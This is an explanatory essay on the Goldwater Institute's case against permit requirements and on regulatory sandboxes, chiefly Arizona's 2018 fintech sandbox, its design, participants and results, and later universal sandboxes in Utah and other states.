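# The Goldwater Institute, Regulatory Sandboxes and Arizona's 2018 Fintech Sandbox

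## The Goldwater Institute and the idea of a regulatory sandbox before 2018

A regulatory sandbox is a program in which approved firms test a product for a limited time, under supervision, while the regulator waives some of its rules. The first opened in Britain in 2016, for financial firms. Arizona passed the first US state sandbox law in 2018. It covered financial technology, or fintech, which means new technical ways of providing services such as payments, lending or investment advice. In 2022 the state opened its program to every industry. Some opponents of strict laws on artificial intelligence now propose sandboxes instead. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank in Phoenix, became involved as a critic of permission requirements in general.

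### The institute and its methods

The Goldwater Institute opened on July 4, 1988, with the blessing of Barry Goldwater, the Arizona senator who had run for president in 1964. According to its *Our Story* page, the institute works mainly in the states because the federal Constitution sets only a minimum of protection for individual rights, which any state may exceed. For almost two decades it was chiefly a research organisation. In 2007 it added a litigation centre, which took on cases such as that of Lauren Boice, who ran a business sending cosmetologists to the homes of elderly and ill clients. Arizona's cosmetology board had threatened to close the business unless Boice opened a salon, which those clients would never visit, but it backed down in 2013.

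The institute also drafts laws, and Benevity's *Barry Goldwater Institute for Public Policy Research*, a profile on a donation platform, lists testimony among its methods. Its legislative work before 2018 included a 2016 Arizona law that stopped cities from banning home rentals through services like Airbnb, and a 2017 law under which the state must show a legitimate public harm before it shuts people out of a profession. The Goldwater Institute's *30 Milestones for 30+ Years of Advancing Freedom* (2018), a list of its proudest achievements, includes both laws but omits Arizona's fintech sandbox, which the state had enacted earlier that year. The institute picked its milestones from more than 300 claimed victories, so the omission is weak evidence, but an organisation that had led the campaign for a first-in-the-nation law would probably have included it.

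### Right to try

The institute's best-known campaign used model legislation, a ready-made bill that an advocacy group offers to lawmakers in many states, to widen access to experimental drugs. In general, a manufacturer may not sell a drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. A seriously ill patient who cannot join a clinical trial may ask for an unapproved drug through an FDA procedure called expanded access, but the FDA, an ethics board and the manufacturer must all agree. "Right to try" laws remove the need for agreement from the FDA and the ethics board. They apply to patients who have no approved options left and to drugs that have passed Phase 1, the small first trials in humans that mainly test dosing and side effects. The patient still needs the manufacturer's consent and a doctor willing to treat them.

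Thirty-three states had enacted versions of the institute's right-to-try bill by January 2017, when members of Congress introduced a federal one. *Safeguarding the Right to Try* (2017), an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, put the number at thirty-seven that July. President Trump signed the federal law on May 30, 2018. In *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, a report for Congress, Bodie (2021) separates two aims behind the campaign. One was to get drugs to dying patients, and the other, which Bodie attributes to the institute and some of the legislators, was to take government out of the patient's decision.

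The law achieved the second aim far more clearly than the first. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* records twelve drugs supplied under the federal law from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. Nobody has published a count of patients. The institute told FactCheck.org, for its 2026 article *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*, that privacy laws prevent it from tracking use. The same article gives the most likely reason for the low numbers, which is that the FDA seldom refused requests. It approved 17,806 of 17,964 single-patient requests for expanded access in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, while manufacturers, who can decline under either route, turned patients down much more often. Even Jeffrey Singer, a supporter of the law and a visiting fellow at the institute until 2026, wrote in the Cato Institute's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* that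 the record is "far thinner than the rhetoric", though he credits the campaign with pushing the FDA to simplify its own procedure.

So removing a required permission may change little if someone else can still refuse. Fintech firms would face the same problem, because banks and federal agencies could refuse them just as the manufacturer could refuse a patient.

### The case against permits

In 2017 the institute published its general argument in *Permit Freedom*, by Timothy Sandefur, a lawyer at the institute. Sandefur starts from the presumption that people are free to act, and that government may take that freedom away only if they harm others. A permit requirement reverses this presumption, because nobody may act until an official agrees. Sandefur calls a country that works this way a "Permission Society". One of his examples is Louisiana, which licenses florists and grades them on the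 "harmony" of their flower arrangements.

Sandefur accepts permits for activities likely to cause serious accidents that nobody can put right afterwards, and thinks they work best where the test is clear and objective. A driver's licence meets both conditions, but many business permits meet neither. In some industries and states, a new company must obtain a "certificate of need" by persuading officials that it will serve the public's "present or future" convenience. Sandefur argues that officials cannot know this. Nobody in the 1980s could have proved that the country needed another chain of coffee shops, and Starbucks discovered the demand by opening shops.

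Delay also does harm, even when regulators eventually let a business proceed. Federal officials took a year and a half to decide that Free World Dialup, an early internet calling company, did not need a permit, and by then Skype had launched from abroad. Permits also give established firms something to lobby for, since a licence is worth more when competitors cannot get one.

This argument is part of a wider disagreement about whether the law should allow new technologies by default. A precautionary rule restricts a technology before anyone has shown harm, often by making the developer show that it is safe. The reason for such rules is that some harms are irreversible, so punishing the culprit afterwards is too late. Sandefur accepts driver's licences for the same reason. Permissionless innovation is the view that the law should allow new products and deal with harms as they appear. Adam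 Thierer, the policy scholar whose book of that name Sandefur cites, points to Amazon and eBay, whose success nobody could have demonstrated in advance. When a rule prevents a product from being made, no one can measure what the public has lost. People who hold the two views can agree that the law sometimes blocks useful products and sometimes allows harmful ones, and still disagree about which error is more common, or worse, for a particular technology.

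Sandefur's remedies come from free-speech law and are more modest than the rhetoric about a Permission Society might suggest. When American courts let the government require a permit for speech, they also require clear standards, a deadline for the decision and a chance to challenge a refusal before a judge. Sandefur wants the same protections for other permits. A case from Mesa, Arizona, shows the limits of protecting only speech. The city council voted three to two to refuse a tattoo parlour a permit because it was not "appropriate" for the location, although it met every safety standard. The owners won in the Arizona Supreme Court because tattooing counts as expression, an argument that a hardware store could not have made.

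The paper therefore ends with a model bill, the Permit Freedom Act, a version of which Arizona later adopted. Its terms are specific:

- The law must state the criteria for a permit in "clear and unambiguous language", and judges decide whether it does, without deferring to the agency.
- The applicant gets a decision within 30 days, or within another period that the legislature sets.
- Agency hearings follow the rules of evidence that courts use, and an agency that has denied a permit bears the burden of persuasion.
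- A court reviewing the decision looks at the law and the facts afresh, with a jury if a party demands one.

Sandefur summarizes the bill as offering protection for "any kind of permit requirement", but its clause on criteria and deadlines covers only permits for "constitutionally protected activity". The courts would decide how much that phrase includes. The bill also leaves every permit requirement in place. It makes officials decide faster and by clearer rules, whereas a sandbox lets a firm begin trading before it has met the full requirement.

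### The British sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses and supervises financial firms in Britain, proposed the first sandbox in November 2015, after the Treasury asked it to look into the idea. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) describes a "safe space" for trying out products on real customers without all the usual regulatory consequences. Ferguson (2016) noted in slides for the regulator that it is a criminal offence for an unauthorised firm to provide financial services. Without a sandbox, a start-up had to pay for authorisation before it could find out whether anyone wanted its product. Banks and other authorised firms could trade, but they worried that the FCA would later take action against them over a new product.

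Both kinds of firm could apply. Applicants had to show that their product was for the financial industry, was new or significantly different from what was on sale, and offered "a good prospect of identifiable benefit to consumers". They also had to explain why they needed a live test and to have studied the relevant rules and risks beforehand.

The FCA waived fairly little. It could lift one of its own rules for a firm only if the rule was unduly burdensome or would not serve its purpose in that case, and only if the waiver did not set back the regulator's objectives. It could not waive rules that came from European Union law. For authorised firms, the FCA could also issue guidance or a letter promising no enforcement action over the test, though such a letter did not protect the firm from claims by its customers. It most often used restricted authorisation, a real licence with requirements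 scaled down to the size of the test and a cap on the volume of business. Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, a law review article on the design of sandboxes, call this "a sort of learner's permit". The comparison is a good one, because the firm dealt with real customers but still needed a licence.

The sandbox opened in June 2016 and took firms in two groups a year, each for a six-month test period. The FCA gave each firm it admitted a case officer, and agreed with the firm in advance on the limits of the test, what the firm would measure and report, and how it would protect customers. The regulator had considered a single standard of protection, such as the informed consent that clinical trials use, but preferred to settle terms case by case. Firms testing automated investment advice usually had to have a qualified adviser check the output. A company that promised to sell a customer's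 house within 90 days, or else lend the customer 95 per cent of its value interest-free, had to hold extra capital in case the houses did not sell.

Every participant also needed an exit plan, so that the test could stop at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. After the test, the firm wrote a final report, the FCA reviewed it, and the firm decided whether to launch. A start-up with a restricted authorisation then had to apply to have the restrictions lifted, which meant meeting the full requirements.

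The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the first two groups. The FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 of those went on to test. Around 90 per cent of the firms in the first group that completed a test were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40 per cent had received investment during or after the test. These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the FCA was reporting on its own program, had chosen the firms for their promise, and did not compare them with similar firms outside the sandbox. The FCA thought it was too early to say whether the sandbox had improved competition.

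The report is more informative about what went wrong. Some firms could not run their tests as planned because banks would not give them accounts. This problem was worst for firms using distributed ledgers, the shared record-keeping technology behind digital currencies. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the initial requirements for becoming an insurer, even for a small trial, and had to partner with an established one.

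Other countries copied the idea quickly, but not all of them required the regulator to approve each firm. Australia's version, which began in December 2016, let a firm start testing if it notified the regulator and met published conditions, including limits on customers and on the value of transactions. Knight and Mitchell note that some scholars regard this as closer to a waiver for a whole class of firms than to a true sandbox. A sandbox usually grants relief to individual firms for a limited time.

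### Fifty states

In Britain, a fintech firm that satisfied the FCA could offer its service across the country, whereas an American firm faced fifty state licensing and enforcement regimes and at least five federal agencies. *First in the Nation* (Watkins, Daniels and Slayton, 2018) put the total at over 115 licensing and compliance regimes for a company that wanted to operate nationwide. The cost of complying with so many regimes favours firms that can raise a lot of money early, and in 2016 California, New York and Massachusetts took 77 per cent of the country's venture capital. A state like Arizona therefore had its own reason to be interested, because making a first trial cheap might attract founders and investors.

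Watkins and Daniels co-wrote Arizona's sandbox law while working for the state's Attorney General, so their article is partly advocacy. They count at least 156,000 federal restrictions on financial services, against roughly 5,200 in the part of Arizona law that governs most of the industry. Arizona could not change the federal rules or the licensing requirements of the other forty-nine states, but it could let a firm test a product on paying customers in one state before spending money to enter the others. Watkins and colleagues describe this as a trade in which the firm gets easier entry to a market and accepts limited access to it.

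Advocates of permissionless innovation have mostly liked that trade. In *How Arizona Is Getting Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer and Skorup praise sandboxes for letting governments and entrepreneurs gain experience with a technology before its full release. Much in *Permit Freedom* supports them, since a live test replaces an official's forecast with evidence from customers. But somebody has to decide who gets into the sandbox, so Sandefur's complaints about permits apply there too. The decision involves judging whether a product is genuinely new or likely to benefit consumers, and Sandefur says officials are badly placed to make that kind of judgment.

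Firms left outside the sandbox have another grievance, which is that a participant can sign up customers on a limited licence while a rival with a more ordinary product may still be paying for a full one. Knight and Mitchell call this advantage a government-granted privilege. They see no easy way round it, because a sandbox that gave its participants no advantage would be of no use to them. Whether the benefits outweigh this drawback depends, in their view, on how a state designs and runs the program. Arizona was about to create the first American sandbox, and it was not yet clear whether it would reduce the need for government permission or only change its form.

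## Arizona's fintech sandbox, 2018 to 2021

Arizona's sandbox began with the state's Attorney General, Mark Brnovich, who called for one in the trade newspaper *American Banker* in September 2017. According to FinRegRag's *Arizona might launch a regulatory sandbox for Fintech*, a commentary from the same week, Brnovich accepted that state-by-state licensing burdens fintech firms but thought states could still do much to help them. His office drafted a bill, HB 2434, and Jeff Weninger, a Republican state representative, introduced it in January 2018. The House Commerce Committee approved it seven to two, according to the Arizona House of Representatives. The Senate passed it 17 to 12, according to LegiScan's *AZ HB2434* (2018), and Governor Doug Ducey signed it the next day, March 22. The sandbox opened on August 3.

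The law put the Attorney General in charge, although other state agencies license lenders, payment firms and investment advisers. Brnovich defended this choice at a fintech conference in April 2018, saying that a prosecutor's office "seems to be the last place you want to be to scam someone", according to Banking Exchange's *Arizona AG digs his sandbox*. He had also told his staff to think less like prosecutors and more like entrepreneurs.

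The Goldwater Institute has no visible part in this history. The Arizona Attorney General's Office said in *Arizona Becomes First State in U.S. to Offer Fintech Regulatory Sandbox* that it had drafted the law and Weninger had sponsored it. When the program opened, the office quoted four supporters in *Arizona Launches FinTech Sandbox Friday*: the Arizona Chamber of Commerce, the group invisionAZ, the Greater Phoenix Economic Council and the state's Commerce Authority. The institute may have approved of the law, which fits much of the argument in *Permit Freedom*, but that doesn't show that it drafted the law or campaigned for it.

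### Admission

HB 2434 covered products that would otherwise need a licence under Arizona's laws on financial institutions, sales finance or investment advice. Watkins and colleagues expected most applicants to offer money transmission, consumer loans or investment advice. Insurance, securities trading and services that only take deposits were not eligible.

The product also had to be an innovation. The act, the Arizona Legislature's *Financial products; regulatory exemption program* (2018), defines this as a new technology, or a new use for an existing one, that has no "comparable widespread offering" in Arizona as far as the Attorney General knows. A product already common in New York could therefore count as an innovation in Arizona, as could a second firm's version of something still rare there.

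The definition of "innovation" left much to the Attorney General's judgment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Fintech Sandboxes* that a new business model could qualify, but that the application form could also ask how the product differed from others on sale. A company with a cheaper way of financing a familiar kind of loan might struggle to answer. The law firm expected the meaning of "innovation" to become clear only from the applications the Attorney General approved.

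Applicants paid $500 and filed a separate application for each innovation. They had to show that they understood their product, had a plan for testing it and could protect customers if the test failed. A licence required much more paperwork. Watkins and colleagues note that the Department of Financial Institutions wanted audited financial statements from licence applicants and could require further applications for each branch and each manager.

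The Attorney General had to consult the agency that would normally regulate the firm, but made the final decision alone. The decision was due within 90 days unless the applicant and the office agreed to take longer.

Arizona's law treated applicants worse than the model bill in *Permit Freedom* would have. It set a deadline of 90 days for a decision, while Sandefur proposed 30. The Attorney General could reject applicants at his discretion, and the law ruled out the usual administrative appeal. He therefore had more freedom to refuse entry to the sandbox than Sandefur would allow an official deciding on an ordinary permit. A rejected firm was no worse off than before, since it could still apply for a licence, but it had no good way to challenge a decision that favoured a competitor.

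### The terms of a test

A participant had 24 months to test its product, and all its customers had to live in Arizona. The act also limited the size of the test, but participants could ask for higher limits if they showed they had enough capital, sound risk management and proper oversight.

| Limit | Basic | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in the test | 10,000 | 17,500 |
| One money transfer | $2,500 | $15,000 |
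| All transfers by one customer | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| One consumer loan | $15,000 | No higher limit |
| All loans to one customer | $50,000 | No higher limit |

Before selling anything, a participating firm had to tell customers, in English and Spanish, that the product was a temporary test, when the test would probably end, and that the state did not endorse the product. If the firm had no ordinary licence, it had to disclose that too. Customers also received the firm's registration number and instructions for complaining to the Attorney General. Anyone using an app or website had to acknowledge these notices before completing a transaction.

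The participant had to keep its ordinary business records and show them to the Attorney General on request. It also had to report any data breach and, if the product failed early, explain what steps it had taken to keep customers from harm. The Attorney General could remove a participant if there was reasonable cause to believe the participant was breaking the law, again without the usual appeal.

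At least 30 days before its 24-month test ended, a firm had to either give notice that it was leaving or ask for an extension. A firm that gave notice had up to 60 days after the test ended to wind down, though a lender still had to service its outstanding loans or find someone else to do so. Only firms seeking a licence could get an extension, which could last up to a year, and they had to report on their progress every three months during it.

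The act allowed the Attorney General to make agreements with other states, federal agencies and foreign regulators so that a participant in one sandbox could operate in another. The office signed an agreement with Taiwan's financial regulator in September 2018 and one with Poland's in October 2019. According to the Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Arizona's fintech sandbox*, the Taiwanese agreement covered only information sharing, in the hope that firms might later test in both places. The legislature set the program to end on July 1, 2028.

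### Laws that still applied

Participants were exempt from most of the state laws that regulate financial products, but not from Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act. Lenders also had to follow the state's limits on late charges, origination fees and interest rates. Watkins and colleagues give the interest-rate limits as 36 per cent a year on the first $3,000 of a loan and 24 per cent on the rest. The Attorney General could add other state rules when approving a test.

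Federal law also still applied. A payment firm, for instance, might have to register with the federal government and run an anti-money-laundering program. Operating a money transmitter without a required state licence is a federal crime, so the legislature tried to protect participants by declaring in the act that they hold "an appropriate license" for the purposes of any federal law that requires one. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that this satisfies the federal requirement, at least according to the Arizona law.

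Brnovich wrote to the Treasury and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), asking them to waive some of their rules for sandbox participants. Watkins later ran the CFPB's innovation office, which oversaw a federal sandbox. In 2022, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's policy brief *How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare* still urged states to negotiate agreements under which the CFPB would automatically accept firms from their sandboxes.

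### A payments start-up in the sandbox

Suppose a start-up has built an app that tenants use to pay rent. Taking people's money to pay their bills counts as money transmission in Arizona, so the firm would normally need a licence. It applies to the sandbox on January 2, 2019, and pays the $500 fee. The Attorney General must answer by April 2 and approves the test on April 1.

The firm may now sign up 10,000 Arizonans. If each of them sent the maximum of $25,000, the test would handle $250 million. But a tenant who pays $1,500 a month could make only sixteen full payments within that limit, with eight months of the test to go. The firm would therefore want the raised limit of $50,000, which covers all 24 payments. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Arizona Attorney General's Office advises payment firms that want higher limits to show how they will check customers' identities and prevent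 money laundering. It sets no minimum bond or net worth, and suggests that a firm with little cash could limit its test to a few hundred customers.

The test ends on April 1, 2021, and the firm must give notice or request an extension by March 2. If it decides to leave, it must stop offering the app in Arizona by May 31. If it wants a licence, it may get until April 1, 2022, to obtain one, and under a 2019 amendment it could also ask to exceed the customer limit during that time. If it still has no licence when the extension ends, it must stop offering the app in the state.

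*Building sandboxes in the desert* (Chamber Business News, 2019), by Mike Patterson, a lawyer, and Caroline Lynch, a government-relations consultant, cites estimates that a firm needs two years and $200,000 to several million dollars to work through the licensing process. The Attorney General's Office put the burden for a single state at several months and tens of thousands of dollars. The smaller figure is the better guide to what a start-up could save in Arizona, because the sandbox let a firm postpone the cost of only one state licence, and avoid it altogether if the product failed.

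### The dispute over consumer protection

Jan Lynn Owen, who headed California's Department of Business Oversight, spoke at the same conference as Brnovich and said that she was "not impressed" by sandboxes. She recalled that executives of the payments company Square had raised the idea of one for California, but had little to say when she asked how it would protect consumers. Reports on the British sandbox had not persuaded her either. Owen preferred a joint effort by state regulators, in which seven states had just agreed to standardise key parts of the licensing process for money services businesses. Standardisation would help a firm ready to expand into several states, but would do less for a start-up that could not afford its first licence.

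The Arizona Banker (2019), a magazine for the state's banks, lists five groups that testified against the fintech sandbox and a similar one for property technology, including the Society of St. Vincent de Paul and the William E. Morris Institute for Justice. Opponents objected that unlicensed firms would handle customers' money without following the state's reporting rules on money laundering, and that the sandbox would admit title lenders, who lend against the borrower's car. The consumer advocate Jean Ann Fox, who told a House committee in 2019 that "toddlers play in sandboxes and grownups play by the rules", argued that companies would shop around for the regulator they liked best.

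Watkins and colleagues reply that a state can make it easier to enter a market without weakening consumer protection. All three had helped to write the law or run the sandbox, so they were not neutral. They point out that the Attorney General kept all his powers against fraud and gained the power to monitor and remove participants. They also argue that competition protects consumers, because customers can leave a firm that treats them badly. Their example is the average cost of sending money around the world, which fell from 9.81 per cent of the amount sent in 2008 to 7.13 per cent in early 2018, as fintech firms entered the business.

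The reply is strongest on the price of loans, because the state's interest-rate limits applied inside the sandbox. Sweetbridge, an early participant offering car title loans, promised a maximum rate of 20 per cent, below the legal limit. The reply is weaker on the danger that a payment firm might fail while holding its customers' money. The Attorney General's staff reviewed each firm individually instead of applying fixed financial requirements, so customers' safety depended on the staff's judgement. The fall in transfer costs is evidence for competition in general, and most of it came before any sandbox existed.

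### Who used the sandbox

The first participant, Omni Mobile, entered in October 2018 to test a payment system at a resort in Tucson. Five more had joined by spring 2019, out of 15 applications. Grain offered savings plans and credit through a customer's existing bank account, and Sweetbridge used blockchain for its title loans. Align gave customers money in return for a share of their future income, ENIAN compared investments in wind and solar projects, and Verdigris provided cheap financial services to people without bank accounts.

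Demand for places was modest. Britain's FCA had drawn about ten times as many applications for its first two groups, although the British market is far larger. Later participants included a lender for home repairs, a firm that refinanced car loans and a payments "club" for medical marijuana businesses. By November 2021 the sandbox had taken in eleven participants in total, according to *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2025).

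The results are much harder to establish, because the Arizona Attorney General's Office lists in *Sandbox Alumni* when each firm entered and left, but not why it left or whether it had obtained a licence. The first ten participants had all left by the end of April 2021. Six left early, after six to 21 months, and three left exactly two years after they entered. Align stayed about 40 days longer, which fits the normal period for winding down. None of the ten clearly used the extra year that the law offered to firms seeking a licence. The firms that left early could have obtained licences, run out of money or lost interest.

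The office has presented one firm, Verdigris, as a success. In *Arizona Attorney General's Office Highlights AZ Company's Success in FinTech Sandbox*, it reported that Verdigris had become the parent of BrightFi, a digital banking platform. BrightFi's chief executive, Michael Coghlan, said that the sandbox gave the company "a degree of latitude" to try things that might otherwise have been more difficult. The office did not say whether the firm had obtained a licence, and one graduate's satisfaction is weak evidence of how the other nine fared.

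The secrecy is partly a result of HB 2434, which exempted the program's records from public inspection. The exemption may have reassured firms with trade secrets, but it also prevented outsiders from checking how the tests went. The legislature did require the Attorney General to describe the program's results every year, and it put that requirement in the law on the office's annual report about housing discrimination.

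Brnovich had hoped the sandbox would attract investment to Arizona. Watkins and colleagues point to Britain, where investment in fintech firms rose from $140 million in the first quarter of 2016 to $375 million a year later, after the FCA opened its sandbox. But these figures compare only two quarters and cover the whole industry, most of which never entered the sandbox. Even if the sandbox did raise investment in Britain, Arizona's might not have the same effect, because a successful test there could lead to a licence for only one state. The Global Entrepreneurship Network found no information on economic growth or jobs for Arizona, and concluded that nobody could tell whether the state's sandbox had achieved its aims.

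### Other states

Arizona nevertheless did better than most of the states that followed it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute found that only Arizona, Hawaii and West Virginia had admitted anyone to a fintech sandbox by November 2021. Hawaii had 16 participants, all in a program for digital currencies. Nevada had accepted applications since January 2020 but received only one, which it rejected because the product was outside the agency's authority. By contrast, 178 companies had taken part in the FCA's two sandbox programs, and 223 in Hong Kong's.

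Some states made entry harder than necessary. Wyoming, for example, required a physical presence in the state, while Arizona and Hawaii were more willing to accept firms from elsewhere. The institute also points out that federal agencies make most of the rules and can still take action against a firm in a state sandbox, which no state could fix through better design.

Utah's experience with legal services supports that explanation. In August 2020 the state's Supreme Court opened a sandbox that let companies not owned by lawyers offer services such as filling in marriage and immigration forms. It admitted 31 firms in about a year. Nabil attributes this to clear eligibility rules and close involvement by the regulator. Utah's power to waive the rules that had kept these firms out probably also helped, since state courts largely decide who may practise law.

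## From financial products to every industry, 2019 to 2026

Arizona extended the sandbox idea to property technology before anyone knew how well the fintech program worked. Governor Ducey signed the Arizona State Legislature's *House Bill 2673* (2019) on March 20, 2019, less than eight months after the fintech program opened. The law created a second sandbox, this one for new ways of renting, selling or managing real estate. Jeff Weninger, who had sponsored the fintech law, also sponsored this one, according to AZ Big Media's *Ducey signs bill creating PropTech sandbox* (2019).

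The legislature put the property sandbox under the Arizona Commerce Authority, the state's economic development agency, instead of the Attorney General. Pioneer Institute's *A Better Way to Regulate*, a survey of state programs, suggests that economic development agencies concentrate on helping businesses start, while attorneys general and financial regulators may put more weight on consumer protection. The authority's chief executive alone decides whom to admit. But under the Arizona State Legislature's *Consultation with applicable agencies*, the chief executive cannot admit firms that belong in the Attorney General's sandbox, or products involving construction work that needs a contractor's licence.

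### Opening the sandbox to any firm

When each industry has its own sandbox, lawmakers must pass a new law to add another industry, and a firm whose product spans two industries may need relief from several agencies. West (2023), in *A Universal Sandbox in Missouri Can Promote Innovation and Regulatory Reform*, gives the example of an agricultural technology company whose product includes elements of fintech. A universal sandbox, which is open to firms in any industry, avoids both problems.

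In 2021, Utah created the first sandbox open to every industry. The state's bill set up an Office of Regulatory Relief inside the governor's economic development office and let it waive laws or regulations for participants. Tests last one year, and the office may extend them for another year.

Arizona followed in 2022 with a much smaller change, HB 2731, sponsored by Representative Steve Kaiser. The 2018 law had required an innovation to provide a financial product or service, or a substantial component of one. The bill deleted that requirement and made technical changes to match, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2731*. It created no new office, left the Attorney General in charge of the program, and kept the other rules, including the novelty requirement. The House passed the bill 39 to 20, Ducey signed it on April 25, and it took effect on September 24.

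Americans for Prosperity, a national group that campaigns for less regulation, led the lobbying. The Libertas Institute, a Utah think tank that promotes sandboxes around the country, called the group's Arizona branch "instrumental" in getting the bill through the legislature and said Libertas had helped too. The branch's director, Stephen Shadegg, argued in *AFP-Arizona Lauds Governor's Action on Universal Regulatory Sandboxes* (2022) that the law would reduce regulations that push up prices. Neither group mentioned the Goldwater Institute, which does not appear to have taken a public position on universal sandboxes.

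### How a universal sandbox works

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, offers lawmakers a model bill, the *Universal Regulatory Sandbox Act*, that closely resembles Utah's law. The bill creates a regulatory relief office in the executive branch and lets each state choose where to put it. It also creates a nine-member committee, with four members from business, three from regulatory agencies and one from each house of the legislature.

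An applicant must list every law it wants the office to waive and the harm that each law guards against. Within five business days, the office sends the application to the agencies that would normally regulate the firm. Each agency has 30 days, or 35 if it asks for more time, to report on the risks and recommend admission or rejection. If an agency misses the deadline, the director must assume that it does not object, so the agency cannot keep a firm out of business by delaying, as it could under an ordinary permit rule.

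A majority of the committee must approve the application, and the office must then sign an agreement listing the waived laws. The director can refuse any application for any reason. The firm gets written reasons but cannot appeal to an agency or a court.

The ordinary regulator's power is less clear. An agency may object that a product fails federal standards, or that it would create a substantial risk to the public or unreasonable costs for taxpayers. But the clause is garbled and does not settle whether the objection is binding. In Utah such an objection was binding, and Libertas Institute's *HB 91* criticized regulators' power to veto applications that both the director and the committee supported. The institute reported that the legislature amended the agencies' power in 2024.

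Few harms automatically disqualify a firm. The agency must identify likely and significant harm to consumers' health, safety or finances, and the committee then weighs that risk against the expected benefits. The office cannot waive taxes, or any law whose suspension would prevent an injured customer from seeking compensation. It must also reject applicants with convictions for significant theft, fraud or dishonesty that bear on their fitness to take part.

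Participants report to the office every quarter. After a firm's second report, and again after it leaves the sandbox, the ordinary regulator must describe any legal changes it recommends. By October 1 each year, the office sends a legislative committee a report on the participants, their cost savings, the outcomes for consumers and the laws it thinks the state should change permanently.

Arizona's program is simpler because the Attorney General alone decides. It mainly lets participants operate without a licence or other authorisation, whereas an office set up on the ALEC model can suspend any state law or regulation named in the agreement, apart from the exceptions above.

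TowPro's test in Utah went much as the designers of sandbox programs hope. The company makes an app that helps police dispatchers find a tow truck by offering the job to one company after another until one accepts. Utah restricted the fees that towing companies could pass on to vehicle owners and prohibited local governments from charging for the cost of dispatch. The office waived both rules in July 2022. *Office of Regulatory Relief* (2025), published by the Utah Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity, reports that by July 2025 the app had handled more than 3,700 tows and halved response times in some areas, and that the test's results contributed to a change in state law in 2023. The governor's office runs the sandbox and has a reason to present it well, but a change in the law is easier to verify than most claims about sandboxes.

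### Few participants

TowPro and Homie Title, a title insurance company, were the only two firms that Utah admitted in the program's first full year. Ishihara (2022), in *Office of Regulatory Relief Annual Report*, counted seven applications, three of which the office had denied. Ishihara (2025), in *Utah Office of Regulatory Relief Annual Report*, told lawmakers that the office received eight applications in fiscal 2024 and had no participants. The General Regulatory Sandbox Program Advisory Committee's *Agenda* (2026) for March mentions two more firms that would complete a year under contract that summer. Utah's universal sandbox has therefore admitted at least four firms since 2021, and probably not many more.

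The unsuccessful applications help explain why. A company selling a hydrogen-based drink wanted relief from federal rules, which Utah could not waive. A wedding venue in Heber Valley did not want to pay to widen the road at its entrance, but several cars had already crashed there because drivers had too little room to slow down. A bathhouse asked for an exemption from public pool rules. The health department opposed the waiver but suggested a special rule for cold plunge baths or a temporary arrangement with the county.

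Other firms did not need the sandbox. A recruitment company that wanted to help foreign-trained health workers obtain licences could deal directly with the licensing division. According to the Libertas Institute, the office's director testified that at least thirteen applicants had gone to the ordinary agency instead. In 2024 Utah formally gave the office the job of looking for outdated laws and reporting them to the legislature. The state's claim that the sandbox has helped "dozens of organizations" must therefore refer mostly to firms that never received a waiver.

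Arizona's results since 2022 are harder to judge. *Welcome To Arizona's Regulatory Sandbox*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, invites applications but gives no number of participants, so it is unclear whether any firm outside finance has used the program. Empey (2025), a lobbyist for the Libertas Institute, told Kansas senators that the fifteen states with sandboxes had taken in around forty participants in total. That figure must exclude Utah's separate sandbox for legal services, which had authorised more than 50 providers by early 2024.

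States have also done little to make a waiver useful beyond their own borders. Seven of the eleven states with sandboxes in September 2022 could agree to accept one another's participants, but West found that none had announced such an agreement.

The idea has spread despite low demand. In March 2025, Empey listed Arizona, Kentucky, Missouri and Utah as the states with universal sandboxes. The following January, legislators introduced the *Universal Regulatory Sandbox Act* (2026) in the Rhode Island General Assembly.

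### Two vetoes in Arizona

Arizona lawmakers have since passed at least two bills to revise the Attorney General's program, and Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed both. Senator Bolick sponsored the first, SB 1366, in 2024. Its short title mentioned blockchain, but the more important change was to the definition of innovation. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1366*, the bill would have admitted "a new or existing idea" and dropped the requirement that nothing comparable be widespread in Arizona. The new definition matched the one in ALEC's model act almost word for word.

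The House approved the bill 34 to 25. Hobbs vetoed it on April 16, 2024, because she considered it too broad and thought it would undermine the sandbox's original intentions, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1366* (2024). Her objection has some merit, since without a test of novelty, a program for experiments could become a general way around licensing.

Weninger's HB 2906, a year later, would have renamed the program the Financial Technology, Digital Assets and Blockchain Sandbox Program and added digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, to the definition of innovation. The new name was odd for a sandbox that had been open to every industry since 2022. The House passed the bill 57 to 0 and the Senate 17 to 12, but Hobbs vetoed it on April 18, 2025. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2906* gives the reason as operational, legal and accounting problems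 that county treasurers had raised. It is unclear how changing the sandbox's name and definitions would have caused them.

The program is still due to end on July 1, 2028, and neither vetoed bill would have extended it. Unless lawmakers renew the program, a firm that enters in late 2026 may not have time for a full 24-month test.

### The Goldwater Institute's alternative

The Goldwater Institute has focused on laws that apply to everyone. Its October 2025 handbook for state lawmakers, *The Freedom Agenda*, proposes thirteen model policies, none of which is a sandbox. Sandboxes are evidently not among the institute's priorities, though the omission does not mean that it opposes them.

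Several of the thirteen deal with permission rules. The Right to Earn a Living Act would give licensing agencies a year to review all their occupational rules. The agencies would have to repeal or change any rule not needed for public health, safety or welfare, or recommend that the legislature do so. Workers could also challenge a rule in court. The Breaking Down Barriers to Work Act recognises licences from other states, and the institute says more than 10,000 workers have used Arizona's version since 2019.

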